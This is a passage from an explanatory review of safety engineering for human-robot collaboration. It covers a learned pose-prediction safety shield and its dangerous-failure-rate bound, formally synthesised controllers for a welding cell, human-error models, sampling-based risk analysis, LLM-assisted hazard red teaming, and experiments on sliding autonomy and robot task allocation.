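The calibration is valid only for people and scenes like those in the calibration set, so the system scores how unfamiliar each image and pose sequence is. It computes these scores from the networks' gradients, which show how strongly an output depends on a network's internal settings. A filter rejects inputs that score above a threshold, which is set to allow about 10% of familiar inputs to be rejected too.

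If the filter rejects an image, the system discards the pose and uses the one it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new prediction only if the last three poses came from images and the movement looks familiar. Otherwise, it keeps using the previous prediction, which can cover a gap of at most 0.4 seconds.

A stricter rule would require all 50 poses to come from images, so one rejected image would block new predictions for two seconds. If the filter rejected 5% of images at random, the system would then have no valid prediction 92% of the time. In the recordings, the rejected images came in clusters, so the two rules differed less. Requiring three poses instead of 50 reduced the share of moments with too few usable poses from 16.6% to 12.6%, which is the 24% reduction in invalid inputs that Thumm and colleagues report. The looser requirement also raised the average prediction error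 by 1.9%.

The 24% is the reduction in how often the system lacked usable poses, but Thumm and colleagues did not count how often a real arm had to stop. Even with the looser rule, the system had a valid new prediction only 75% of the time. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the spheres for reused predictions, so the 99.99% target does not strictly apply when the system reuses one.

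The filter's tests were fairly easy. It had to distinguish the recordings from pictures of tigers and from movements with the frames in random order, and it ranked the unfamiliar input higher in about 99% of pairs or more. A worker in a bulky apron, half hidden behind a housing, would be a more useful test. The filter may detect unfamiliar scenes, but on the familiar recordings it removed only two of the 436 predictions that failed.

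### From a miss rate to an hourly limit

In the test recordings, a joint was outside its sphere 0.016% of the time, against a target of 0.01%. To turn this into a rate per hour, Thumm and colleagues first count a prediction as failed if any of its 130 spheres misses its joint. If the misses never coincided, about 2.1% of predictions would fail. Several spheres often miss together, and Thumm and colleagues estimate the chance of a failed prediction at 1.3%. This figure appears to include an allowance for sampling error already, because the final limit follows from it without further adjustment.

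Most failed predictions are harmless, since the person may be across the room or the arm moving the other way. To find out how many are dangerous, the team replayed the failed predictions in a simulation alongside a recorded pick-and-place movement. They placed the person at random positions and angles around the robot, and started the arm at random points in its cycle. Out of 265 billion placements, four led to a contact that the shield had wrongly ruled out.

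Four cases in 265 billion give an estimated rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the count could have been low by luck. To be 99.9995% confident, the team has to allow for a true rate as high as 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, at which they would have expected about 21.5 cases. They require the same confidence in their limit on the chance of a failed prediction, so both limits hold together with 99.999% confidence.

The shield checks the arm's movement every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. Multiplying the three numbers gives

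PFH_D ≤ 900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

or 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours. The calculation is cautious in one respect. A new camera frame arrives only once in every ten checks, so a single bad prediction can count several times.

The first two numbers multiply to 11,700, so the calculation allows for a faulty prediction in more than three checks every second. The limit stays low because these faults almost never happen when the arm is about to reach the person. The result therefore depends heavily on where the person is.

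### More time near the arm

The simulation assumes that one person is always within 10 m of the robot and is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. That figure might be realistic for someone who occasionally refills a tray, but a worker who drives screws into a housing while the arm holds the bracket would spend far longer in its path.

If the time in the arm's path rises tenfold, to 23 minutes per hour, with everything else unchanged, the limit rises to 9.5 per million hours, which is in level b. Repeating the simulation would probably give a lower limit of about 3.3 per million hours, still in level b, because 40 dangerous cases establish a rate more precisely than four do. The original limit is so close to the top of level d that about seven more seconds per hour in the arm's path would move it out of that level.

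The required level could rise at the same time. At 2.3 minutes per hour, the person is exposed for about one twenty-sixth of the operating time, which is short enough for the lower exposure category if the visits are infrequent. At 23 minutes, the exposure is too long for that category, and a machine that needed level d could now need level e.

This also means a manufacturer could take credit for the person's absence twice, once when choosing the required level and again when calculating PFH_D. IFA derives PFH_D from the quality of the components, the effectiveness of self-tests and the system's tolerance of faults, none of which depends on where the person is standing. Thumm and colleagues count a failure as dangerous only if the arm touches the person. If the person were in the arm's path for the whole hour, their limit would scale to about 25 dangerous failures per million hours, which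 is in level a.

Random placement also makes the person's movements independent of the arm's. In assembly work they are linked, because the worker reaches for the bracket just as the arm delivers it. When a prediction fails during a sudden reach, the arm is therefore more likely to be approaching than in the simulation.

The calculation covers only one person, so it leaves out a colleague who walks over to help. The system also treats a view with nobody in it as unfamiliar, although in a factory the arm is safest to run when the workspace is empty.

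The evidence about how people move comes from very few people. The calibration data are half of one person's recordings, and the test data are another person's. The 99.999% confidence allows for chance within those recordings and for successive predictions sharing most of their input, but it can't allow for workers who move differently. All 265 billion placements reuse the same few hundred failed predictions, so more computing time would not add new kinds of mistakes.

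The team also removed test data in which any part of the body moved faster than 2 m/s, because the comparison method assumes that nobody does. Sudden, fast movements are probably among the hardest to predict and the most dangerous near a robot arm. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a limit of 1.6 m/s, about 2% of joint positions in the test recordings fell outside the range the limit allowed, so people exceed these limits in ordinary activities.

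### What level d requires besides a low failure rate

Thumm and colleagues say that meeting a limit on PFH_D is necessary but not sufficient for a performance level. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture. It sorts architectures into categories, and in category 3 a single fault must not disable the safety function. According to IBF Solutions, the robot standards before 2025 required both category 3 and performance level d. The camera system has only one channel with no backup, so it cannot meet category 3 by itself.

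The limit of 0.95 failures per million hours covers only prediction errors. A frozen camera, a crashed computer or a worn brake could also leave the worker unprotected, and engineers normally add the failure rates of all the parts in a safety function. To stay within level d, all other failures combined would have to stay below 0.05 per million hours, which by itself is a level e requirement. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives formulas for calculating the share from hardware with one or two channels, but Thumm and colleagues do not calculate it.

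A second channel would also need protection against causes that can disable both channels at once, such as overheating or dirt, which could cover both cameras if they are mounted in the same dusty corner. Running the same network on two computers would help if one computer broke, but both copies would make the same mistake about the worker's arm.

Software is harder to assess because a network can run exactly as programmed and still misjudge a movement. The standard requires engineers to plan how they will prevent design errors and to validate each safety function by analysis and testing. But according to DGUV, the software section of the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for AI. A research project at RPTU, a German university, aims to develop a certification procedure for humanoid robots and a safety computer that can run AI and qualify for level e.

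Timing also needs evidence, because the designers of a safety function must specify how quickly it has to respond. The median prediction took 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, and a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm in that time. The team has not yet established a maximum prediction time.

Thumm and colleagues also ran the system on a real Franka Emika arm. In every test, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but they do not report how many tests they ran. The real arm used a single depth camera, whereas the recordings came from two ordinary cameras. The limit of 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours therefore does not apply to the set-up they tested with a person.

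## A work-cell controller verified against a mathematical model

The camera system of Thumm and colleagues only determines when an arm must stop. A cell with several machines also needs rules for which machine to stop, how far to restrict the others and when to start again. A mistake in these rules can hurt somebody even if every sensor and brake works. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes a method that generates such rules from a mathematical model of the cell and checks them against it. The method produces a safety controller, which is software that detects a hazard, moves the cell into a safer mode and, where possible, returns it to work.

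### A welding cell with four hazards

The example is a cell at a UK company, which the University of Sheffield has copied in its laboratory. An operator and a fixed robot arm exchange workpieces at a shared workbench, and the arm takes them to a spot welder. At the company, a range finder and a light barrier trigger an emergency stop if somebody approaches the welder or reaches into the workbench while the machines are active.

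Stopping everything whenever a hazard occurs interrupts production, so the new controller has a separate response for each hazard. The responses use the collaboration modes from the robot standards, such as limiting the arm's force or adjusting its speed to how far away the person is.

| Hazard | Response | When normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The person and the arm are both using the workbench | The arm stops but stays powered | The person has left the workbench |
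| The person is at the workbench while the arm is elsewhere | The arm limits its force if it brings a workpiece | The person has left the workbench |
| The person is in the guarded area while the arm or welder is active | The welder switches off and the arm adjusts its speed to the person's distance | The person has left and acknowledged a notification |
| The person is close to the welding point while both machines are working | The welder switches off and the arm stops | The person has left and the cell has gone through a reset |

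The software makes every change to a safer mode without asking anyone, but the cell can't return to normal until the person leaves. Gleirscher and Calinescu give each response a score for disruption to the process, nuisance to the operator and effort by the machines. An emergency stop scores 10 for disruption, 2 for nuisance and 1 for effort. These scores are the designers' judgements, and nobody timed how long an interruption lasts.

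### Checking a small model

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a violation is, as well as whether one is possible. Suppose a person enters a cell in 10% of work cycles, the sensor misses 1% of entries, and 20% of missed entries end in contact with the arm. The chance of contact in one cycle is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.0002.

Let x_k be the chance of contact within the next k cycles. With no cycles left, it is zero. Otherwise, contact either happens in the next cycle or it doesn't, in which case k − 1 cycles remain:

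x_k = 0.0002 + 0.9998 × x_(k−1)

Repeating this step 500 times gives a 9.5% chance of contact over 500 cycles. A cycle without contact can go three ways: nobody enters, the sensor detects the person, or the sensor misses the person but no contact follows. There are therefore 3^500 possible histories without contact, and the calculation covers them all without listing them individually.

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A limit of 2% over 500 cycles is

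P≤0.02 [ F≤500 contact ]

where P is the probability and F means "at some point". This is a risk budget with contact as the loss and 500 cycles as the exposure. A controller that keeps the arm at its normal speed fails, at 9.5%. Suppose a second controller runs the arm more slowly, so that only 2% of missed entries end in contact. Its risk is 0.00002 per cycle and about 1% over 500 cycles, so it passes.

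The model can also leave the speed of each cycle open, which makes it a Markov decision process, a model in which choices determine some steps and chance determines others. A policy is a rule that makes all the choices, and a model checker can search for the best one. If a normal cycle takes 60 seconds and a slow one 75, the fastest policy within the 2% limit runs 56 cycles at normal speed and 444 slowly. This is 14 minutes faster than running all 500 cycles slowly, which takes more than ten hours. The policy works only if the model tracks the number of completed cycles, which multiplies the number of states to search.

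### Generating controllers and ranking them

The welding cell is too complicated to model by hand in this way, so Gleirscher and Calinescu use two programs. Designers use the first, YAP, to describe each hazard, the sensor that detects it, the possible responses and the conditions for resuming work. Each hazard can be inactive, active or under control. Further states cover an accident and a hazard that the sensor has missed.

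YAP turns these descriptions into commands for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Each command specifies when the arm, welder, operator or controller may act, and what changes as a result. The designers also rank the modes and activities by risk. YAP uses the ranking to discard any safety response that would move the cell into a riskier mode, so PRISM has fewer options to search.

PRISM first checks the model for mistakes. Each hazard must be possible but not inevitable, and the cell must be able to finish a production cycle. If a hazard could never occur in the model, every controller would appear to handle it perfectly.

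It then searches for policies that score well on the designers' chosen objectives, such as the highest productivity within a risk limit. This limit is set in points. While a person is close to the active welder, each welding step adds 10 points and moving the arm to the welder adds 5. Designers can use the totals to rank controllers, but not to determine how likely an injury is. For that, they have to check the chosen policy separately against a formula like the one above.

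Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven versions of the model, adding one hazard or type of accident at a time. The largest had about 22,000 states, and no search took longer than 54 seconds on a laptop processor. For each policy, they calculated the probability that the cell returns to a safe state without an accident after the controller detects a hazard. The table gives the lowest and average probability over all detected hazards for two objectives.

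| Latest addition to the model | States | Highest productivity: lowest, average | Least nuisance and effort: lowest, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to the welder | 322 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Person in the guarded area | 930 | 0%, 88% | 95%, 98% |
| Injury from welding sparks | 1,088 | 0%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| Person and arm both at the workbench | 7,675 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
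| Person at the workbench without the arm | 21,281 | 0%, 71% | 100%, 100% |
| Arm touches the person | 21,965 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Arm hits the person hard | 21,670 | 0%, 72% | 100%, 100% |

The most productive policy avoided every accident after detection in only three of the seven models. In the other four, at least one detected hazard always led to an accident. The policy with the least nuisance and effort avoided every accident in six models.

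### What a score of 100% leaves out

These percentages apply only after the controller has detected a hazard. Gleirscher and Calinescu assume that an operator enters the active cell 10% of the time, that the range finder misses 5% of entries, and that 20% of missed hazards end in an accident. Treating these as rates per cycle, as in the small example, gives an accident risk of 0.1% per cycle and about 39% over 500 cycles. Even a controller with a score of 100% would not prevent these accidents, because the range finder has missed the operator.

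A policy in this method also makes choices for the operator, so when PRISM looks for the best policy, it can pick operator behaviour that suits the controller. Under the objective with the best results, only the controller's actions earn points, so the controller tends to act first. Gleirscher and Calinescu defend this by arguing that software usually reacts faster than a person. They also acknowledge that a high score may partly result from the operator's choices, so it isn't firm evidence that the controller is effective.

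The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In the second model, the chance of avoiding an accident is reportedly at least 92% under the worst possible policy, yet its lowest value under the most productive policy is 0%. That value should also be at least 92%, because no policy can do worse than the worst one. The comparison between objectives is therefore better treated as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about the welding cell.

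### Adding human error

Setting an entry rate of 10% treats the operator much like a component that sometimes fails. Askarpour surveys more detailed approaches in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020). Cognitive models represent what people know and intend, task models divide a job into steps, and probabilistic models estimate how often people take each action. A cognitive model can explain why somebody trusts a robot too much, but it often has too many states to search. Askarpour argues that safety analysis depends mainly on what people do, whatever their reasons, and recommends a task model that includes probabilities and human errors.

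In the welding cell, the operator's task might be to wait for the arm to leave, place a workpiece, step back and press start. One classification in the survey has eight simple kinds of error, including leaving out a step, repeating it, doing it too early and doing it too late. An operator who forgets to step back is still at the workbench when the arm returns. If each of the four steps can go right or go wrong in eight ways, one cycle has up to 6,561 versions, not counting what the arm is doing.

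Askarpour, Mandrioli and two colleagues developed SAFER-HRC (2016), a method that describes each action by what must be true before, during and after it. A program then searches for sequences of actions that break a safety condition. According to Gleirscher and Calinescu, the cell in this model pauses whenever a safety condition is broken, whereas their own controller can choose among several responses. Askarpour's group later added simple human errors to its models.

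This kind of search doesn't need probabilities, so it can find a dangerous sequence that nobody has ever observed. But it gives a bizarre series of mistakes the same weight as a common slip, and Askarpour warns that it can produce a huge number of false alarms. Probabilities would help sort the alarms, but estimating them requires data. Askarpour suggests that factories record how often people move around the workspace, interrupt the robot or trigger an emergency stop.

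Gleirscher and Calinescu had no such records from the company and call their probabilities "best guesses". In the small example, a wrong guess can reverse the result. If the sensor misses 5% of entries instead of 1%, the slower controller's risk over 500 cycles rises from 1% to 4.9%, well over the limit. The controller passes only if the sensor misses no more than about 2% of entries.

People may also change their behaviour in response to the controller, which a model with a fixed entry rate would not account for. If the slower arm makes operators impatient and they enter in 25% of cycles instead of 10%, the risk rises to 2.5% and the controller fails again.

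### Checking every case or a sample

To keep the search manageable, Gleirscher and Calinescu reduce the operator's position to four places: at a table, at the workbench, inside the cell or at the welding point. A hand 5 cm from the gripper is therefore represented the same way as one 50 cm away. A simulation can include exact positions and movements, but this creates infinitely many cases, so engineers can check only a sample.

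In *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Silano, Afifi and colleagues did this for a drone that hands a tool to a worker on a power line. They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which applies to quantities that vary over time, such as position and speed. During a 17-second flight, the drone must avoid an obstacle and the area behind the worker. It must hover in front of the worker for five seconds, then approach from the worker's preferred direction at no more than 0.4 m/s.

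STL gives each requirement a score that is positive if the drone meets it and zero or negative if it doesn't. At 0.3 m/s, for example, the drone is 0.1 m/s under the speed limit and scores 0.1. The lowest score counts when a requirement must hold throughout a period or several must hold together. This single number shows how close a flight came to breaking any requirement, although finding it means comparing margins in metres with margins in metres per second.

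The planner took about 11 minutes to find a path. Silano and colleagues then kept the path fixed and scored it against 15,000 randomly drawn positions of the worker. They repeated this for four standard deviations, from 35 to 87 cm in each horizontal direction. The simulated worker stood still during each flight and didn't react to the drone.

The published results don't show how often the drone would break a requirement. A score counts as a violation only if it is zero or lower. For the smallest variation, the value at risk at the 80% level is about 0.96, which by Silano and colleagues' definition means that about 80% of scores are at or below 0.96. They interpret it as a 20% risk of violation. Their CVaR figures are about 0.02, although CVaR can't be lower than value at risk at the same level. The bounds for the two measures always add up to 1, which suggests a mistake in the calculation.

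Counting the flights that scored zero or less would have been simpler. If none of 15,000 did, the team could be 95% confident that the chance of a violation was below 0.02% for workers whose positions vary in the same way.

Sampling is much less efficient for rare events. In the small example, the slower controller causes one contact in 50,000 cycles on average, so a simulation of 15,000 cycles has about a 74% chance of showing none. To establish with 95% confidence that the controller meets the 2% limit, engineers would need about 74,000 simulated cycles without a contact. A model checker calculates the risk directly from the three probabilities. It makes sense to use model checking for the rules that switch modes and sampling for movements that a few fixed places can't represent.

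### Searching for hazards outside the model

Neither method can find a hazard that the designers left out. The model of the welding cell has only one operator, and the cell may restart once that person has left. If a second person were standing behind the welder, the real cell could restart with that person inside, yet every check on the model would pass.

*Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), by Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues from the University of Michigan and NASA, proposes a way to look for such omissions. In red teaming, one group tries to expose weaknesses in another group's plan. Here a simple chatbot questions a "blue team" about its model of a task, and the blue team revises the model in response. The blue team consisted of ChatGPT and one of the researchers.

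Each round has three stages. The chatbot first lists what could happen under the current model, so that the blue team can rule out impossible events and plan for unlikely ones. It then questions the assumptions behind each action. For the welding cell, it might ask whether the area is really empty when the operator presses reset. Finally, it asks broader questions, such as whether independent sources on failures exist. ChatGPT made many suggestions but often struggled to turn them into workable changes, so the researcher kept only two to five at each stage.

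Sheetz and colleagues tried this in eight settings, including a lunar habitat and a home with curious children and pets. They took possible failures from outside documents and included a random selection in each of 400 planning tasks. A standard planning program found a safe way to reach the goal in 350 tasks, including 44 of the 50 home-cleaning tasks. More rounds of questioning generally improved the results.

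The outside documents make this a fairer test than one based on failures that ChatGPT had suggested. But success means only that a plan works within the revised model. Sheetz and colleagues didn't compare the method with an ordinary hazard review by experts, so we don't know which finds more hazards. In one setting, the answers began to repeat after about six rounds, but ChatGPT may not have found all the hazards by then.

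The team also used what it had learned from the exercise to train two real robots to choose safe responses. The robots succeeded in 10 of 12 trials. Both failures occurred because the lighting changed how colours looked to the camera, so the robot missed a hazard even though its model contained the right response. Sheetz and colleagues accept that their method doesn't by itself solve the problem of "unknown unknowns".

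### How far a proof applies to the real cell

The main objection to verified controllers is that the proof covers only the model. In *Risk Structures* (2019), which sets out the theory of risk behind the controller, Gleirscher divides situations into safe, dangerous and unlabelled. Designers can treat unlabelled situations as dangerous until they have shown them to be safe, or as safe until they have shown them to be dangerous. Gleirscher mostly takes the second approach because the first can be too restrictive. This makes the objection more serious, because a hazard that nobody thought of is then treated as safe.

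The model also leaves out timing. In part of one policy for the welding cell, the arm and welder carry out another work step after the controller detects the person, and the stop takes effect only after that step. The model can't show whether the step takes a tenth of a second or five seconds. A model that includes times can still be wrong about them. Silano and colleagues assumed that their drone would need at most 0.4 seconds to recalculate its path after a disturbance. In their simulations, the median recalculation took about 0.75 seconds and the longest took 2.65 seconds, during which a drone flying at 0.4 m/s covers more than a metre.

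Tests have the same limitation, since they cover only the cases that someone ran. A written model at least makes its assumptions open to challenge. A safety inspector who reads that the sensor misses 5% of entries, or that the cell has only one operator, can ask for evidence or a correction. This is a good reason to build models, but any particular model can still be inaccurate.

Designers can also make weaker assumptions about people. Orlandini and colleagues, whose work Gleirscher and Calinescu cite, treat the control problem as a game in which the controller must reach its goal safely whatever its surroundings do. The guarantee holds for every human action in the model, however unlikely. But a controller that must protect someone who ignores every warning may keep the cell stopped for much of the day. Gleirscher and Calinescu expect trained operators to make mistakes but not to act maliciously.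 They plan to explore this game-based approach in later work.

Another reply is to test the finished controller. The 2020 paper did not run it in either cell, and turning a policy into a working program can introduce new errors. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to validating the control software, and the 2022 journal version includes testing. *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) also uses probabilistic model checking to build a controller, in this case for a mobile robot working alongside a person in a prototype cell. Tests like these can reveal programming errors and slow reactions, but not how operators will behave after a year in the job.

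Engineers can measure some of the probabilities before anyone relies on the proof. In the small example, the slower controller needs a sensor that misses at most 2% of entries. To test this, someone could walk into the cell about 150 times in different ways with the arm switched off. If the sensor detected every entry, the engineers could be 95% confident that it met the requirement for entries of that kind. They can't measure the chance of contact after a missed entry this way, because the arm would have to move towards people the sensor had missed. That figure has to come from simulation, tests with dummies or accident records.

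## Teams in which people and robots hand control back and forth

The controller for the welding cell changes mode by itself, and the operator only has to leave for work to resume. In other teams, a person takes over part of the job and later gives it back. This can keep a robot from failing, but only if the person is available, understands the situation and can do better than the robot. Researchers have measured how these handovers affect speed, success and effort, mostly in laboratories and with few participants.

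### Building a frame with three robots

*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes a test of sliding autonomy, another name for adjustable autonomy. At Carnegie Mellon University, three robots built a square frame from four beams and four connectors, as a rehearsal for assembling large structures in space. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a mobile arm pushed the beams in. A remote operator could help, using video, a computer-drawn view and a knob that moved in every direction.

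Sheridan and Verplank distinguished traded control, in which either the person or the computer is active at a time, from shared control, in which both are. The frame robots allowed both. Their software split nearly every task into an action and a check on whether the action had worked, and a person could take over either part. If the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the person could steer the camera while the software watched for the marker, because the person had a better idea of where to look. The arm inserted beams itself, but the person judged whether each beam was in, because the gap was about as small as the camera's measurement error.

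An operator can closely watch one robot and intervene at will, but can't do this for a whole team, so the robots need to be able to ask the operator to take over. Circumstances can also force a change in control, as in Reinmund and colleagues' example of a remotely controlled rescue robot that loses its connection and has to carry on alone.

Sellner and colleagues compared two handover schemes against full autonomy and full remote control. Under system initiative, only the robots could start a handover. The operator did something else, with the screen off, until a sound signaled that the robots needed help. Under mixed initiative, the robots could still ask for help, but the operator watched throughout and could step in at any time. The operator was told to step in whenever they could finish part of the job faster than the robots.

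The researchers had hoped to recruit newcomers, but after 14 hours of training newcomers were still three times slower than experts, so two project members served as the operators. In each run, one side of the frame was attached. Each operator completed 12 runs by remote control, 16 under system initiative and 20 under mixed initiative, in random order. The robots did another 24 runs alone.

Remote control took 12 to 15 minutes per side on average, while the other three modes took about 7 to 8. The robots succeeded in 75% of runs on their own and 96% under remote control. Success generally rose with human involvement, so mixed initiative did better than system initiative. Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, report the same pattern for three robots and an operator, with speed close to full autonomy and reliability close to remote control.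 Both also worked on Sellner and colleagues' paper, so this is not an independent replication.

The speed advantage is more certain than the gain in reliability. The success rates correspond to 18 and 23 successes out of 24, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if both modes were equally reliable. The reported times leave out failed runs, which makes the robots look faster than they are. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the team then starts again, full autonomy would take almost 10 minutes per finished side, and remote control about 14.

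The gap widens over a whole frame. If failures on different sides are independent, robots that complete 75% of sides would finish 32% of frames without a failure, compared with 85% for operators who complete 96% of sides.

Handing part of the work to robots doesn't always improve a team's performance. Sellner and colleagues mention an experiment by Nielsen, Goodrich and Crandall in which three robots mapped a building. More autonomy tended to reduce the operator's workload, but the team performed best under full remote control. In a study of robots for soldiers, Barnes and colleagues found that operators did worse with semi-autonomous ground vehicles than when they steered the vehicles directly.

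### The operator's attention

In the frame experiment, mixed initiative needed the operator's full attention for the whole run. It roughly halved the operator's time per side compared with remote control, but only system initiative allowed the operator to do another job. A scale of autonomy levels would place mixed initiative between remote control and full autonomy, which would suggest, wrongly in this case, that it needs only some of a person's time.

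After each run, the operators filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort and frustration. Both gave remote control about twice the workload score of the handover schemes. Under system initiative, one reported a low workload, but the other found it frustrating. Sellner and colleagues suspect that the robots called the more skilled operator so often that she could hardly return to her other task. A less skilled operator would get few calls but would still have to stay available. The questionnaire doesn't capture boredom or frequent interruption well, so the scores may miss much of the burden of being on call.

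*Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005), an earlier paper from the same project, found that the mental demand on the operator rose in proportion to the gain in efficiency. A manager who looked only at output would miss this extra demand.

### When a robot should ask

The frame robots decided whether to ask by comparing how long the task would take if the robot or the person made the next attempt. After i failed attempts, the expected time if the robot tries next is

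E_robot(i) = p_i × s_i + (1 − p_i) × (f_i + E_best(i + 1))

where p_i is the robot's chance of success, s_i and f_i are the times a successful and a failed attempt take, and E_best is the lower of the expected times for the robot and the person at the next attempt. The software estimated these values from earlier runs and kept separate records for each operator.

Suppose a robot inserts a beam successfully 80% of the time on its first attempt and 60% on its second. A successful attempt takes 60 seconds and a failed one takes 90, while the operator always succeeds in 100. If the robot goes first and hands over after a failure, the expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (90 + 100), or 86 seconds. This is less than the operator's 100, so the robot should try before asking for help. If the first attempt fails, the expected remaining time with a second attempt is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (90 + 100), or 112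 seconds, so the robot should then hand over to the operator.

If the operator first needs 30 seconds to find out what went wrong, the operator's time rises to 130 seconds. The robot's second attempt now has an expected time of 124 seconds, so the robot should try again before asking, and it would ask too early if it ignored this delay.

The calculation minimises time without limiting risk. The robot would make a second attempt to save six seconds even if another failure might bend the beam beyond repair. The calculation also sets no limit on how often the robot asks, whereas the sorting robot has a budget for questions. Sellner and colleagues considered a fuller cost model that would include labour and repairs, but left it for later work.

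They also describe three practical faults. An operator who tried to return a task usually got it straight back, because the software repeated its calculation and reached the same answer. If the robot gave up near the end of a task, the operator could finish it in seconds, which made the operator's record look better than it should. The software also didn't account for how busy the operator was, so several robots could ask for help at once and then stand waiting.

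Operators rarely gave control back voluntarily. The robots mostly had to wait until an attempt had run well past its usual time before asking for the task back.

### Finding out what went wrong

An operator who has been doing something else needs time to understand the situation. In a second experiment, 32 people each did 24 trials and played a video game between trials. In each trial, they watched a recording of a failed attempt to insert a beam and chose which of seven errors had occurred. They saw either a still image or the last 5, 10 or 20 seconds of the attempt, in one of four combinations of camera views and computer graphics.

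People answered fastest after 5 to 10 seconds of video from the main camera, with or without the computer-drawn view. Response times included watching the clip, so a short replay saved more time than it took. Accuracy was highest with 20 seconds of video and more camera views, although 20 seconds was not significantly better than 10. In *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006), accuracy peaked with 10 seconds of video from three cameras.

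Designers therefore have to choose between a quick diagnosis and a more reliable one. Sellner and colleagues note that they did not measure the time people would spend on the repair. An operator who pulls on a beam that has merely stopped short of its slot could easily lose more time than a longer replay would have taken.

Handovers also depend on how much the operator trusts the robot. Under mixed initiative, an operator who trusts it too little will take over work that the robot does faster. One of the two operators was slower on average under mixed initiative than under system initiative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sellner and colleagues think she may have stepped in too eagerly.

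An operator who trusts the robot too much may wait for a request for help that never comes. Under system initiative, the same operator's success rate was no better than the robots' alone, which would happen if the robots didn't detect most of their failures. Suppose robots fail in 25% of runs and an operator can rescue every failure they report. If they report 60% of failures, the success rate rises from 75% to 90%. If they report only 20%, it rises to 80%, and a more skilful operator would not raise it further. Sellner and colleagues recommend mixed initiative whenever robots can't detect most of their own failures.

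### Who assigns the work

A person can also hand over the job of deciding who does what. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 24 people, mostly students and young professionals. Each worked with a wheeled PR2 robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit before building it. The robot could only fetch kits, while the two people could also build.

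Every participant worked under three arrangements, and the researchers varied their order. The participant assigned all the tasks, chose only their own and left the rest to the robot, or let the robot assign everything. In all three, the robot used a scheduling program to decide the order of the tasks. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
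|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

Teams took 63% longer when the participant assigned everything, and more than four-fifths of the extra time went on planning. The participants wrote their plans on blank paper and made each kind of plan only once, so they would probably have become faster. A factory could also spread out the planning time by using one plan for ten batches, which would cut the disadvantage of human planning from 347 seconds per batch to about 90.

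The evidence that the robot's plans made assembly itself faster is weaker. Assembly took 62 seconds less with the robot's plans than with the participants' own, a little under half a standard deviation of the paired differences. The p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which are more lenient than two-sided ones. Practice made about as much difference as the choice of planner, since participants were 66 seconds faster in their third session than in their first.

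Gombolay and colleagues found that participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer some control over the plan. Both differences in willingness were statistically significant, but the paper reports only test results for these ratings, not averages, so it doesn't show how strong the preference was. Participants who spent less time idle were not noticeably more satisfied.

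When participants could choose, they gave themselves 11–12% more work than the robot would have given them. Gombolay and colleagues connect this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long other people's will. The frame operator may have been similarly eager to take over, and both the operator and the participants may have been wrong about who was faster.

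A second experiment replaced the robot with a human colleague who worked at the same pace. The colleague pretended to plan with pen and paper, but the schedules came from the same program. Participants felt that this colleague understood and appreciated them more than the robot did. When they chose only their own tasks, they now took about 11% less work than the program would have given them. The division of authority also affected their ratings of the colleague less than their ratings of the robot.

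Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. Their experiment supports this for a complicated schedule that a computer can solve in 30 seconds. It doesn't show that people should have no say, because the researchers didn't test a robot that proposes a plan and lets the worker change it. Several participants suggested this arrangement, which would keep most of the speed and let tired or bored workers swap tasks.

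The participants also worked with the robot for only 90 minutes, and it posed no threat to their jobs. One participant who preferred to do the planning said there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". An employee who had followed a robot's schedule for five years might agree. Reinmund and colleagues found almost no qualitative research on how people experience robots whose autonomy changes, so the long-term effects are largely unknown.

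### Learning when to act alone

The frame robots learned who was faster at each task. A competence-aware system also learns how much supervision it needs. The version that *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes in most detail gives the robot four autonomy levels.

| Level | What the person does | What the robot can learn from |
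|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | No feedback signal |
| Verified | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approvals and refusals |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | Overrides, or their absence |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No feedback signal |

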